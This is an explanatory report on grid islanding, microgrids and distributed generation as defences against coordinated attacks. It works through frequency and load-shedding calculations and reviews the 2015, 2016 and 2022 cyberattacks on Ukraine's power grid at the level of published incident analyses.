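# Grid islanding and distributed generation as protection against coordinated attacks on power systems

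## Power grids, islands and distributed generation: the basics

An electric power grid is the network of power plants, wires and switching sites that delivers electricity to its users. In a large grid, generators turn in step across thousands of kilometers, and a fault in one region can black out the next. Engineers can limit that spread by building a grid that splits into parts that run alone, or by replacing a few large plants with many small generators near the people who use the power. Civil-defense planners began considering both methods decades ago as protection against bombers and saboteurs. Hackers are now a threat as well, and a hostile AI system may one day be another.

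### From power plant to user

A large plant generates electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts (voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire). Transformers raise this to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for long-distance transmission, which reduces the power lost as heat. At ten times the voltage, a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current, and because the heat loss is proportional to the square of the current, it falls a hundredfold. Near a city, other transformers lower the voltage again. Some large factories take their power at 12,000 volts or more, while North American homes take it at 120 and 240. These figures come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario.

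Transmission is the long, high-voltage stretch of the grid, and distribution is the last, low-voltage stretch. Substations connect the two. They change the voltage, and operators use them to switch power from one line to another. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, a substation can hold transformers, voltage regulators, capacitors, and switching, protection and control equipment. Its circuit breakers are heavy switches that can interrupt a line carrying full current. If a power plant's substation fails, the plant cannot deliver its output, even if the plant itself still works.

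Electricity divides among all the paths open to it, with more flowing through those of lower impedance, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. When a line goes out of service, its share moves immediately to neighboring lines, which may then overheat, sag into trees and go out too. Operators guard against this with the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to remain reliable after losing a key generator or line. The rule suits failures caused by lightning or worn-out equipment, but it does not guarantee that the grid will survive a coordinated attack that disables several components at once.

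### Why supply must match demand every second

Most of the power on a large grid is used the instant it is generated, although batteries now cover short gaps. Any mismatch between generation and demand changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. Too much generation raises the frequency, and too little lowers it. Large swings make turbines vibrate and can damage their blades, so protective devices disconnect generators before that happens. If the grid was already short of generation, disconnecting generators makes the shortage worse.

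The last defense is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some users so that supply and demand match. Automatic relays disconnect users in blocks when the grid's frequency falls too far. A clinic in a disconnected district loses power too, unless it has its own line or generator.

### What operators see and what they can do by hand

Operators run all this through the control system, meaning the computers and field devices that let them watch and switch grid equipment remotely. They read voltages, line flows and breaker positions on a screen. From the same room they open and close breakers and adjust the output of plants. NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, ranks the loss of this picture among its eleven main risks, as NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) records. (An EMS, or energy management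 system, is the software that helps operators keep track of the grid's condition.)

Losing the control system does not in itself cause a blackout. Breakers stay in their last position, and the relays inside substations still react to faults. But operators have much less information about a system that changes all day. Crews can drive to substations, read the instruments and operate switches by hand while a dispatcher coordinates them by telephone or radio.

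The North American Transmission Forum, an industry body, calls manual operation a "spare tire" in *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), and its experts expected the ability to sustain it to decline with time. Much depends on how many tasks crews must do by hand and whether enough crew members have trained for it. Rebuilding a collapsed grid without a working control system is harder still. A joint study by FERC (the US federal energy regulator) and NERC (2017) examined that problem.

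### Islands, microgrids and small generators

Islanding means running part of a grid on its own generators after a planned or accidental break separates it from the rest. In a severe disturbance, generators fall out of step with one another, and the grid can split into unplanned islands. Each island then settles at its own frequency, which depends on the generators and users inside it. An island with too little generation has to disconnect some users (shed load) or collapse. Too much generation raises the frequency, which can also shut the island down.

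Distributed generation means many small power sources close to the users, such as rooftop solar, gas engines and batteries. EPA's *The Electric Power Grid* also defines it by location, as generation at or near the end-user. A small cogeneration plant, which produces electricity and useful heat together, also fits, though some are as big as ordinary power stations. A microgrid is a local group of generators and users that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. The critical load is the users that must keep power, such as hospitals, water pumps and heating plants.

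A town full of solar panels is usually not a microgrid, because many small generators can only follow a grid that is already running, and they stop when it stops. *Brittle Power* (Lovins and Lovins, 1982) explains that utilities worried a customer's wind turbine might energize a line that a repair crew believed dead, so many of them encouraged or required equipment that shuts down with the grid. The owner then loses power even though the turbine still works. An isolation relay, which disconnects the generator from the dead street line, protects the crew just as well and leaves the owner with power. To run without the grid, many small sources today also need electronics that can set voltage and frequency for themselves.

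A generator may also be too small for its island. One sized for a hospital will trip on overload if the island includes the whole district. Someone has to decide beforehand which users stay connected and install switches to disconnect the rest.

With those things in place, even modest equipment is useful. In 1980 a thunderstorm cut off the power in West Chicago on the day officials were dedicating a solar-powered gas station. According to the Lovinses, it was the only station that could pump gas that day.

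### Three kinds of attack

Whether islands are worth building depends more on what has to happen before the power comes back than on whether a physical attack or a cyberattack cut it off.

Sometimes an attacker switches off lines and transformers without damaging them, and operators have to switch them back on. On December 23, 2015, intruders in the computers of Kyivoblenergo, a Ukrainian electricity distribution company, disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, and SANS, a security training institute.

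An attacker can also disable control devices, which leaves the heavy equipment intact but prevents operators from controlling it remotely. Behr and Sobczak (2016) reported in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that the 2015 intruders also left behind a program that erased parts of the software operators needed for a remote restart. Crews still restored power within six hours because the substations had kept their Soviet-era manual controls. Restoring power at a fully automated substation could have taken much longer.

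Destroying heavy equipment is worse, because switching cannot restore a burned-out transformer. According to *Energy System Resilience*, published by the International Energy Agency in 2026, Russia has used its inherited knowledge of the Soviet-built system to target the substations that connect Ukraine's key generators, and the repairs are slow and expensive. The agency adds that Russia can attack any capacity Ukraine restores again.

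These categories overlap somewhat. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that generators can be damaged if they fall even modestly out of step, so an attack that begins with switching could in principle end with broken machinery. The distinction still matters when choosing protection. In a three-hour outage, a hospital's diesel generator provides most of the protection needed, and an elaborate microgrid adds little. A microgrid may be very valuable after the loss of a major substation, provided that its fuel, batteries and staff last as long as the repair.

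### Resilience and unserved energy

Engineers have long measured reliability, which concerns the failures they expect. A common planning standard in the United States allows a shortage of generation to force load shedding once in ten years. Resilience concerns events beyond what engineers plan for. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), a study by a committee of experts for the US Department of Energy, treats resilience as the ability to prepare for a large outage, limit its effects, restore service quickly and learn from it. The distinction matters because, among 1,002 outages on the US high-voltage system between 1984 and 2015, very large ones were much more common than the pattern of smaller ones would suggest. A grid with an excellent everyday record can still be vulnerable to a very large outage.

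Comparing the resilience of different grids requires measuring how much power users lose, for how long, and which users lose it. Unserved energy combines the first two measures. It is the electricity that users wanted but did not get, calculated by multiplying the missing power by the length of the shortfall.

A long power shortage can do as much harm as a larger but shorter one. The blackout of August 14, 2003 cut off 61,800 megawatts of load and affected an estimated 50 million people, and some parts of the United States waited two days for power, according to the Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). If all of that load had stayed off for two days, the unserved energy would have been about 3 million megawatt-hours. Much of it returned sooner, and assuming a steady recovery over the two days gives about 1.5 million. In mid-January 2026, Ukraine's demand was 18 gigawatts and its system could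 supply roughly 11, by the IEA's figures. That 7-gigawatt gap is about a ninth of the load lost in 2003, but if it held around the clock, it would add up to the same 1.5 million megawatt-hours in nine days. The real gap narrows at night, so it would take longer.

Unserved energy can be a misleading measure of an outage's harm because it counts a megawatt-hour for a water pump the same as one for an advertising sign, so which users lose power needs to be considered separately. In the New York City blackout of July 1977, essential services made up several percent of total demand, but their loss accounted for roughly 83 percent of the estimated direct costs, according to an engineering analysis that the Lovinses drew on. Dark streets and dead traffic signals contributed a good deal to the looting and traffic accidents. The analysts thought several hundred megawatts of small generators might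 have kept essential services going, but only if engineers had wired the generators to those users in advance and set them up to keep running through a grid collapse.

### *Brittle Power* and the case for dispersal

That same book made the fullest early case that dispersed energy is safer energy. It began as a study that the Pentagon's civil-defense agency commissioned in 1979, when most of Washington thought of energy security as a matter of foreign oil. The Lovinses argued that domestic pipelines, refineries and power grids were at least as exposed, and that a few people could probably black out most of the United States. They thought guards and fences would not fix this, and wanted a system of small, varied parts that normally work together but can separate when something fails and keep working alone. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, *Preface to the 2001 Edition of Brittle Power*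 (Lovins and Lovins, 2001) restated the case and called less vulnerable architecture, along with action on the causes of hatred, the only effective protection.

Their best historical evidence comes from Japan in the Second World War. Small, scattered hydroelectric plants produced 78 percent of the country's electricity and suffered 0.3 percent of the bomb damage to its power plants. Larger thermal plants produced the rest and suffered nearly all of the damage. Location may explain part of this difference, because the thermal plants were damaged in raids on cities, and a mountain dam of any size is safer from such raids. Dispersal also protected Japan by making each plant a poor use of a bomber. That protection weakens if one shared flaw lets an attacker reach thousands of small generators with little more effort than reaching one.

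The book's main quantitative support is narrower than it looks. The Lovinses cited the analyst Edward Kahn, who compared two imaginary grids of equal reliability, one powered mainly by large thermal plants and the other by wind turbines with slightly more storage. Kahn then assumed that every source did worse than planned. Once reliability had fallen by ten percent or more, the thermal grid was about five times less reliable than the wind grid, whose designers had allowed for interruptions from the start. The result supports designing grids for poor performance, but Kahn was testing intermittent supply, not small or scattered supply, and his model left out transmission and distribution lines. The Lovinses acknowledged that scattering power plants was not enough. Israel had deliberately dispersed its energy facilities, but a transmission failure in 1979 still blacked out virtually the whole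 country.

Ukraine has renewed the case for distributed generation. The IEA's *Empowering Ukraine Through a Decentralised Electricity System* (2024) recommends solar, wind, batteries and small gas turbines as a central part of reconstruction, partly because equipment spread across the network withstands targeted attacks better. It also recommends that operators be able to monitor and control the small units, which requires many communication links. In its 2026 report, the IEA warns that distributed systems create thousands of potential entry points for hackers.

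Dispersing generation may help or hinder recovery from an attack. The Lovinses expected it to help. They pointed to experiments in which predatory mites and their prey died out together in an open enclosure but survived in a partitioned one, because mites from the next compartment could recolonize an empty one. An undamaged island might revive its neighbors in the same way. But operators have to match islands carefully before joining them, and repair crews may face many small sites instead of one large one. Protection can also hinder repair at a single site. The National Academies give the example of a barrier that keeps floodwater away from a transformer but also restricts access for heavy equipment.

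Few people propose to do without the large grid, and the National Academies committee expected most American customers to depend on it for at least two more decades. The open questions are how readily it should split into islands, and whether splitting would limit the damage from a coordinated attack, delay the recovery, or both. If splitting halves the power lost but more than doubles the length of the outage, more energy goes unserved than if the grid had stayed whole. Users might still be better off if the power that stays on supplies hospitals and water pumps.

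## How part of a grid keeps running after it is cut off

When a region loses its connection to the main grid, it has only the generators that were already running inside it, and their output rarely matches demand. Spinning machines make up the difference for a moment, but automatic equipment must correct the mismatch within a few seconds at most. After that, the region depends on its fuel, batteries and operators.

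### The first second

The rotor of a large generator stores energy as it spins. In an island that is short of supply, users draw the missing power out of that store, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls with them. The fall begins at a rate of

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where df/dt is the change in frequency in hertz per second, f0 is the normal frequency (50 or 60 hertz) and ΔP is supply minus demand in megawatts, which is negative in a shortage. S is the combined rating of the running generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt. H, the inertia constant, is the energy in the spinning machines at normal speed divided by S. At H = 4 seconds, the rotors hold as much energy as the generators would deliver in four seconds at full rating. The 2 appears because the energy of a spinning mass depends on the square of its speed, so a 1 percent drop in frequency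 releases about 2 percent of the energy.

If a 50-hertz island with S = 100 MVA and H = 4 seconds has a demand of 100 megawatts and a supply of 70, its frequency falls at 50 × 30 / (2 × 4 × 100), or about 1.9 hertz per second. It is 1 hertz low in about half a second. Solar panels and batteries have no rotors, so an island that runs mostly on them can have a much lower H. With H = 1 second, the frequency falls at 7.5 hertz per second and is 1 hertz low in 0.13 seconds.

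Both rates are dangerous. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, uses a threshold of 1 hertz per second. A total blackout could follow if both halves of a split grid exceed it, according to its *Project Inertia Phase II* (2025). By the formula, a shortage of 16 percent of S reaches that threshold when H is 4 seconds, and a shortage of 8 percent reaches it when H is 2 seconds.

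### Load shedding against the clock

Automatic load shedding has to stop the fall in frequency before the generators' own protection disconnects them. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* requires continental European grids to start shedding at 49 hertz by disconnecting 5 percent of national demand. By 48 hertz the total must reach 45 percent, give or take 7 percentage points, in at least six steps of no more than 10 percent each.

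A relay needs time to measure the frequency and trigger the disconnection, and European rules allow it up to 0.15 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Technical background for LFDD* (2014) explains that planners have to account for this delay when they size the steps. In the example island, suppose that there are six evenly spaced steps, that the first disconnects 5 megawatts and each later one disconnects 8, and that every step takes the full 0.15 seconds. With H = 4, the first block of users loses power when the frequency is about 48.7 hertz. Three more blocks follow, and the fall almost stops near 48.3 hertz, with 29 megawatts of demand disconnected against a shortfall of 30.

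With H = 1, the frequency drops past all six settings before the first block is off. All six blocks then disconnect, removing 45 megawatts of demand to cover a gap of 30 megawatts. The frequency falls to about 47.5 hertz, the level at which many small European generators trip, and the 15-megawatt surplus then raises it at almost 4 hertz per second. This calculation leaves out the generators' response. A turbine's governor (the device that adjusts its fuel or steam) would be too slow to change the result much, but a battery could respond in time if it had enough spare power.

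The European percentages also apply to a whole country, so a particular island may contain many of the users that the relays can disconnect, or hardly any.

On September 28, 2016, South Australia's grid accidentally became an island for about a second before it collapsed. Two tornadoes about 170 kilometers apart had damaged three transmission lines almost simultaneously, and the grid suffered six voltage dips in two minutes. Nine wind farms cut their output by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. More power flowed in from the neighboring state of Victoria to replace it, until a protection scheme disconnected the link. The island's supply was then about 1,000 megawatts below its demand of 1,826 megawatts, according to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), a report by the Australian market operator, AEMO. No substantial load shedding took place before the collapse, and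 about 850,000 customers lost power. AEMO concluded that collapse was inevitable once the state had separated from the rest of the grid.

Eight of the nine wind farms reduced output because their turbines had a preset limit on how many voltage dips they would ride through in two minutes. Five of these farms had a limit of two dips, and the other three had a limit of five. The simulation models that AEMO had for these farms left the limit out. This was a common-cause failure, the loss of many units at once through something they share. It matters for any plan that relies on scattered generators because the distance between the farms gave no protection against it. AEMO's modeling indicates that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept generating. Their owners have since raised the limits.

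Load shedding also addresses only one kind of collapse. ENTSO-E (2026) reported that it operated in Spain and Portugal during the blackout of April 28, 2025, but could not prevent the collapse because the underlying problem was excessive voltage. Disconnecting users lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

### How generators share the load

If an island survives its first seconds, its generators still have to share a changing demand, usually through droop control. Each generator raises its output as the frequency falls, by its rating × (frequency drop / nominal frequency) / droop. With a droop of 5 percent on a 50-hertz grid, a fall of 2.5 hertz would take a generator from zero to full output.

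Suppose an island has a 10-megawatt generator and a 40-megawatt generator, both with a 5 percent droop, and demand rises by 5 megawatts. The frequency settles 0.25 hertz lower, and the small generator supplies 1 megawatt more while the large one supplies 4 megawatts more. They don't need to communicate, because both measure the same frequency. This is useful after an attack on communications, as long as the generators' settings are still correct.

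Droop leaves the frequency slightly off its normal value, so an operator or a central controller later adjusts the generators' targets to restore it. Alternatively, one generator can run at zero droop and hold the frequency constant, provided it is large enough to take up every change in demand. Two such generators can work against each other if their measurements differ even slightly, so an island normally has only one.

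### Inverters that follow a grid and inverters that form one

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current. A grid-following inverter measures the voltage wave on the line and feeds in current in step with it. If the wave disappears or becomes erratic, the inverter has nothing reliable to follow. A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave, and the connected users determine how much current flows. *Network-Independent Incremental Passivity Conditions for Grid-Forming Inverter Control* (2025) lists droop among several ways to control a grid-forming inverter. Other methods imitate a spinning rotor, which lets a battery slow a fall in frequency much as a heavy rotating machine would.

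A grid-forming inverter needs energy it can draw on immediately, so it is usually paired with a battery. *Field Verification of Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Power Plant Performance for Transmission System Reliability* (Hoke, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that large solar plants without batteries have little choice of grid-forming equipment. Nearly all the inverters on large grids have been grid-following. According to pv magazine (2025), the EU plans to require grid-forming capability from new storage and renewable plants above 1 megawatt. Existing plants would be exempt unless their owners substantially modify them, and household solar systems are far below the size threshold.

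Some inverters can switch from grid-following to grid-forming mode when an island forms, but the switch can fail. *Ideally-Smooth Transition between Grid-Forming and Grid-Following Inverters based on State Mapping Method* (2026) reports laboratory experiments that showed large oscillations during an unassisted change to grid-forming mode, which can shut the inverter down. A control method that matched the inverter's internal state before and after the change removed the oscillations.

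### Why rooftop solar shuts down in a blackout

Ordinary rooftop solar also stops for legal reasons. IEEE 1547, the main American standard for connecting small generators, requires them to detect an unintended island and stop energizing it within two seconds. This protects repair crews, who may believe the line is dead. Many breakers also reclose automatically shortly after a fault, in case its cause, such as lightning or a branch, has gone. If the island has drifted out of step with the main grid by then, reconnecting them can damage equipment on both sides.

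Protection can detect an island passively and disconnect a generator when voltage or frequency leaves a permitted range. An inverter can also test actively by trying to shift the frequency slightly, which will change the frequency of a small island but not that of a large grid.

Passive detection is weakest when supply and demand match. Nayak, Daccò and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Unintentional Islanding Risk*, simulated that case on a model of a real 20,000-volt network in southern Italy. The network had 54 loads, a 5-MVA grid-following inverter and two diesel generators of 0.45 MVA each. When the diesels ran at fixed output, the island drifted out of range and shut down after 12.5 to 21 seconds, and islands with heavier rotors lasted longest. When the diesels regulated frequency and voltage, the island kept running indefinitely, although they made up only about 15 percent of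 its generating capacity. The frequency in those runs peaked as high as 51.85 hertz, slightly above the 51.5-hertz limit, so the result appears to depend partly on the protection's four-second delay.

The same controls that would let a neighborhood keep its power during an attack make an accidental island harder to detect. Distribution companies discourage accidental islands, even where the generators could sustain them, because of the danger to people and equipment.

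Tighter detection can also disconnect small generators when the main grid needs them most. ENTSO-E's *Need for Synthetic Inertia* points out that some small generators use a fast change in frequency as a sign that they are in an island. The frequency can change just as fast on a large grid that has just lost a power plant, and the small generators would then disconnect. To avoid this, a rule for small generators has to let them ride through disturbances on the main grid and still make them shut down when they are cut off from it. A standard solar installation usually has neither the isolation switch nor the grid-forming inverter that a house needs to keep its own power legally.

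### Choosing where to split

An accidental split tends to cut a region off from power it badly needs, because overloaded lines trip first and a line is often overloaded by supplying such a region. South Australia lost its link to Victoria while it was importing heavily. AEMO afterwards limited the flow on the link so that losing it would not, by itself, change the state's frequency faster than 3 hertz per second. It also required a minimum number of conventional generators to keep running.

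A planned split puts the boundary where it does the least damage. Engineers first identify groups of coherent generators, whose rotors swing together after a disturbance. They keep each group in its own island because generators that swing against each other can break up the island. *REGRID-QAOA* (2026) bases the number of islands on the number of coherent groups, then searches for the boundary that interrupts the least power. It also requires each island to be internally connected and to stay within the grid's physical limits.

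*Q-MAP* (2026) compares boundaries by adding up the weights of the lines to be cut, where a line's weight is the average size of the power flows measured at its two ends. Opening a line that carries 60 megawatts into a region scores 60. Opening one line that carries 40 megawatts in and another that carries 40 out scores 80, although the region loses no net supply. A low score means less sudden rerouting, but planners still have to check the balance of supply and demand inside each island separately. The search is also large, because there are more than 10^29 ways to divide 100 substations into two groups, including those that leave a group in disconnected pieces. Both studies test quantum computing methods on the problem.

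Operators also have to decide when to split the grid. If they split it too early, they break up a grid that might have recovered, and if they wait too long, the generators have already lost step. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reviews several ways to decide. Some rely on coherent groups that engineers calculated in advance, which may be wrong for the disturbance that occurs. This weakness is serious in a coordinated attack, which may cause a combination of failures that nobody has studied. Demetriou and colleagues (2019) proposed choosing both the boundary and the moment of the split in real time. Ayer and Gokaraju (2020) used the relays at individual generators to detect instability, which avoids relying on a wide communication network that an attacker might also disrupt. *Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization* (2026) presents a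 method for planning the split and the later reconnection together.

With enough preparation, a planned island can be very large. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian-controlled grid at 9:09 on February 8, 2025, according to *In one heartbeat with Europe*, a statement by the Latvian transmission operator AST. They ran alone for about 29 hours, until they joined the continental European grid at 14:05 the next day (Modern Power Systems). The Council of the European Union (2025) recorded that consumers were not affected. The three operators had prepared for years and chose the date themselves, but an attack would not give them that time or choice.

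The outlook for accidental splits in continental Europe is worse. ENTSO-E studied theoretical breaks in the grid and found that splits in which frequency changes faster than 1 hertz per second in both halves become much more common between its 2030 and 2040 scenarios, as inertia falls and regions exchange more power. It proposes that every country keep its inertia constant, H, at 2 seconds or more for half of the year by 2035, and later for 90 percent of it. The extra inertia could come from grid-forming inverters with storage, or from synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that burn no fuel. Even then, ENTSO-E expects some splits to cause blackouts.

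### Islands that run on inverters

The best recent field evidence on inverter-run grids comes from Kauai, Hawaii. On November 21, 2021, the loss of a power plant there made the grid's frequency oscillate 18 to 20 times a second. Hoke and colleagues simulated several remedies. One was to raise the droop of the grid-following inverters from 3 to 4 percent, so that they reacted less strongly to each change in frequency. Another was to convert one solar and battery plant to grid-forming control. The utility made that conversion in August 2022. When the same power plant tripped again on April 2, 2023, the frequency was much more stable.

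The utility later had to de-energize transmission lines in the path of a brush fire, which left the west end of Kauai as a separate electrical island. A grid-forming plant operated inside the island, and Hoke and colleagues analyzed the island's first several minutes. Their analysis is good evidence that such a plant can get through the transition, but it provides little evidence about whether the plant can last for days.

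In the California desert, San Diego Gas & Electric replaced diesel generators with a battery inverter as the lead source of its Borrego Springs microgrid. *Grid Resiliency with a 100% Renewable Microgrid*, by Abcede, McGrath and colleagues, describes field tests in which inverters started the microgrid from a complete shutdown, ran it as an island and handled sudden changes in load. In earlier laboratory work, the team aimed to keep the frequency within half a hertz while demand varied between 10 and 100 percent of full load. The team had not yet islanded the whole town on inverters, so it simulated more than 100 of them running together.

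### What ends an island later

After the first minutes, fuel becomes a limit. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a steady output of 1 megawatt takes about 6,000 liters a day. A two-day supply is enough for most storms, but after the loss of a major substation the generators need repeated deliveries, and every island in the region may be relying on the same depot. Gas engines don't need deliveries by truck, but they usually have no fuel stored on site, so they stop if the pipeline loses pressure.

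A battery's power rating is how much power it can supply at once, and its energy capacity determines how long it can keep supplying it. In August 2017 the Illinois utility Ameren ran a microgrid for 24 hours on wind, solar and a battery of 250 kilowatts and 500 kilowatt-hours. The battery's charge started at 97 percent and never fell below 88, according to Energy-Storage.news' *S&C, Ameren hold successful 24-hour islanding test on microgrid system*. At full power the same battery would have been empty in two hours. It lasted because the wind and sun covered nearly all of a modest demand, which they might not do in a dark week in January. A full battery can't absorb surplus solar power, so the island must then cut back its panels or let the frequency rise.

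Short circuits are a less obvious danger. Fuses and many relays recognize a fault by its very high current. A conventional generator can supply five to seven times its rated current into a short circuit, while an inverter can supply little more than its rated current, as Nayak and colleagues note. In their Italian network, a short circuit near the substation could draw up to about 5,000 amperes through the transformer when the main grid was connected. When the network was cut off, the inverter and the two small diesels could supply only around 300 amperes, about twice the normal load current. Protection set for the larger current might not act, leaving a damaged line live, or might act so slowly that the island collapses first.

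Engineers can install relays with separate settings for islanded operation, or change how the inverters respond to faults. *A Protection-Interoperable Fault Ride-Through Control for Grid-Forming Inverters* (2025) takes the second approach and tests it on a simulated 100-megawatt source and a 100-kilometer line. AEMO recommended a search for specific risks to protection systems if South Australia is islanded again. It also warned that some wind farms in such an island might not ride through even ordinary voltage disturbances.

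Demand keeps changing while the island runs. In a large grid, the switching of thousands of kettles and motors averages out, but in a 1-megawatt island, a single 200-kilowatt pump is a fifth of the total. With a 5 percent droop, starting it would lower a 50-hertz frequency by half a hertz. If the pump's motor starts directly from the line, it can briefly draw five times its running current or more, which may overload a grid-forming inverter that could easily supply the running pump. In the evening, solar output falls and people turn on lights and heating, so an island that had power to spare at noon may have to disconnect homes, or supply different streets in turn, to keep its hospital and water pumps running overnight.

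## The cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015, 2016 and 2022

Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022, and Ukrainian defenders stopped a larger attempt in April 2022. These cases show what a remote attacker can do to a working grid, and how much of the harm depends on how power is restored. Ukrainian utilities ended the first blackout by sending crews to close breakers by hand, without using islands or microgrids.

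### December 2015: three distribution companies

The intruders began by emailing malicious attachments to employees of Ukrainian power companies. When some employees opened the files, the intruders got into the office computers, stole passwords, and then used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control systems. E-ISAC and SANS concluded that the intruders had gained access more than six months before the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study for the US Department of Energy, puts the likely start in May 2014, 575 days before the blackout. It counts 48 traces of the intrusion that staff might have noticed beforehand and rates 34 as relatively easy to notice, although traces are much easier to recognize once investigators know an attack followed.

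On the afternoon of December 23, the intruders opened breakers at three regional distribution companies: Kyivoblenergo, Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo. Operators at two of them watched the cursors on their screens move as the intruders opened the breakers. At Kyivoblenergo, the intruders sent the commands from their own computer. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), the US government's official account, all three attacks came within half an hour and about 225,000 customers lost power. The storm in South Australia nine months later cut power to almost four times as many customers.

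Sources disagree on the number of substations. Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30, seven of them at 110,000 volts and 23 at 35,000. E-ISAC and SANS give a total of at least 27 for all three companies, which they suspected was too low and which must be incomplete if Kyivoblenergo's count is right. Idaho National Laboratory gives more than 50. *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, a retrospective by the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, mentions 30, apparently the Kyivoblenergo figure. More than 50 is the most plausible total because it is the only one high enough to include the other two companies' substations.

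The intruders also worked to delay the recovery. They erased computers in the control rooms and corrupted the devices that pass commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even after repairing their computers. Thousands of fake calls blocked a call center. Sobczak and Behr (2016) recount in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that one control center also lost its backup power at 6 p.m.

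E-ISAC and SANS stress that the attackers cut the power by using the control systems much as an operator would, rather than through this sabotage. They add that the malware only helped the attackers get in and slowed the repair. A company that had searched its network for one particular malicious program could therefore still have had its substations switched off.

Crews restored power at Kyivoblenergo after about three hours and everywhere within about six. Remote control took far longer to restore because the companies could not trust their networks and had to replace the ruined devices. Idaho National Laboratory found that they were still operating substations by hand more than two months later. This required extra shifts through the winter and left the companies less able to respond to other problems.

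Mild weather helped limit the harm from the outages. Afternoon temperatures in much of the country were above 10 degrees Celsius, in a month when Kyiv averages about 2 below zero. Hospitals and important government buildings already had backup generators, and many people in the affected areas were used to power cuts.

The evidence for this sequence is good, although CISA based its account on interviews at six Ukrainian organizations and the American team could not independently review the technical evidence. Members of the SANS team saw technical data, and E-ISAC and SANS rated the cyberattack as confirmed. In 2021, the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

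### December 2016: one substation near Kyiv

At 11:53 p.m. on December 17, 2016, the devices that monitor and control the breakers at the Pivnichna (North) substation, just outside Kyiv, went offline. The substation takes power from the 330,000-volt transmission grid and feeds the city's distribution network. The attackers' malware opened every breaker there, according to the Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*. C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, reported that power was back by 1:05 a.m., 72 minutes after the first failure.

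The outage cut off roughly 200 megawatts of load, about a fifth of the city's consumption, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), which are university teaching notes. If all of that load had stayed off for the full 72 minutes, the unserved energy would have been 240 megawatt-hours, about one six-thousandth of the 1.5 million megawatt-hours estimated for the 2003 blackout in North America.

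The 2016 attack used a new method, however. In 2015 several people had opened the breakers by remote control, but in 2016 a program known as Crashoverride or Industroyer opened most of them on a schedule. *Anatomy of an attack* (2018), by the security researcher Joe Slowik, describes the 2016 attack as the first in which malware semi-autonomously disrupted grid equipment. A program can send commands to many sites in the same second, including more than a team of intruders could control by hand. The 2016 attackers apparently wanted to use the program for this purpose. They tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached far fewer than they intended, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*.

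Investigators told C4ISRNET that power was easier to restore in 2016 than in 2015 because the attackers had only deactivated the control devices at the substation. In 2015, they had permanently ruined such equipment.

### Whether the 2016 attackers wanted to destroy equipment

Slowik, then at Dragos, later proposed an explanation for why purpose-built malware caused a blackout of only 72 minutes. The malware included a tool for disabling protective relays, which signal a breaker to open when the current through it becomes dangerous. In Slowik's reconstruction, the attackers meant to open the breakers first, erase the control computers and then disable the relays. They had seen Ukrainian crews rush to restore power in 2015. This time the crews would have reconnected unprotected equipment, and a surge could have burned out a transformer or another part that takes months to replace.

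The relay tool failed. Dragos attributes the failure to how the attackers implemented the step, and SecurityWeek's summary of the research mentions errors in the code.

Disabling protection does nothing to prolong an ordinary switching outage, so a plan to cause damage explains the relay tool's presence well. The order of the steps also fits such a plan. The evidence that the plan would have worked is much weaker. A disabled relay can lead to damage only if a fault or surge occurs while it is out of action, and other protection at the substation may still disconnect the line. Slowik acknowledged that it was unclear whether the attackers would have achieved physical damage even with working code.

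Dragos' abstract, SecurityWeek's article and Slowik's later talk all present the same reexamination of the malware, so their agreement adds little support for the theory. In early 2017, before researchers had publicly analyzed the malware, some investigators suspected that the attack was mainly training. The attackers may well have intended damage, but the case does not establish that a cyberattack can readily destroy a transmission substation.

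Even though this plan is uncertain, it matters for defense because it targeted the recovery procedure. Crews restored power after the 2015 attack by quickly switching breakers manually, and if Slowik is right, the 2016 attack depended on them doing so again. Crews can guard against this by checking the protection systems before they close a breaker, but each check makes the blackout longer.

### April and October 2022

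In April 2022, during Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers tried to cut power to more than two million people with a new version of the 2016 malware, according to Black Hat's *Industroyer2* (2022), the summary of a security conference talk. That is about nine times the number of customers who lost power in 2015. The speakers attributed the attempt to Sandworm, a hacking group that the US Department of Justice places in Russia's military intelligence service.

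*Thrice Is Nice*, Slowik's talk on the attacks from 2015 to 2022, gives the best overview of how the 2022 attempt compares with the earlier ones. The attackers appear to have targeted about nine substations. They combined the breadth of the 2015 attack with the automation of the 2016 attack, and they placed data-wiping programs on several kinds of computer to slow the recovery. Slowik found nothing in the known tools that pointed to physical destruction. The component meant to open the breakers seemed likely to work, which suggests that the developers had learned from their mistakes in 2016.

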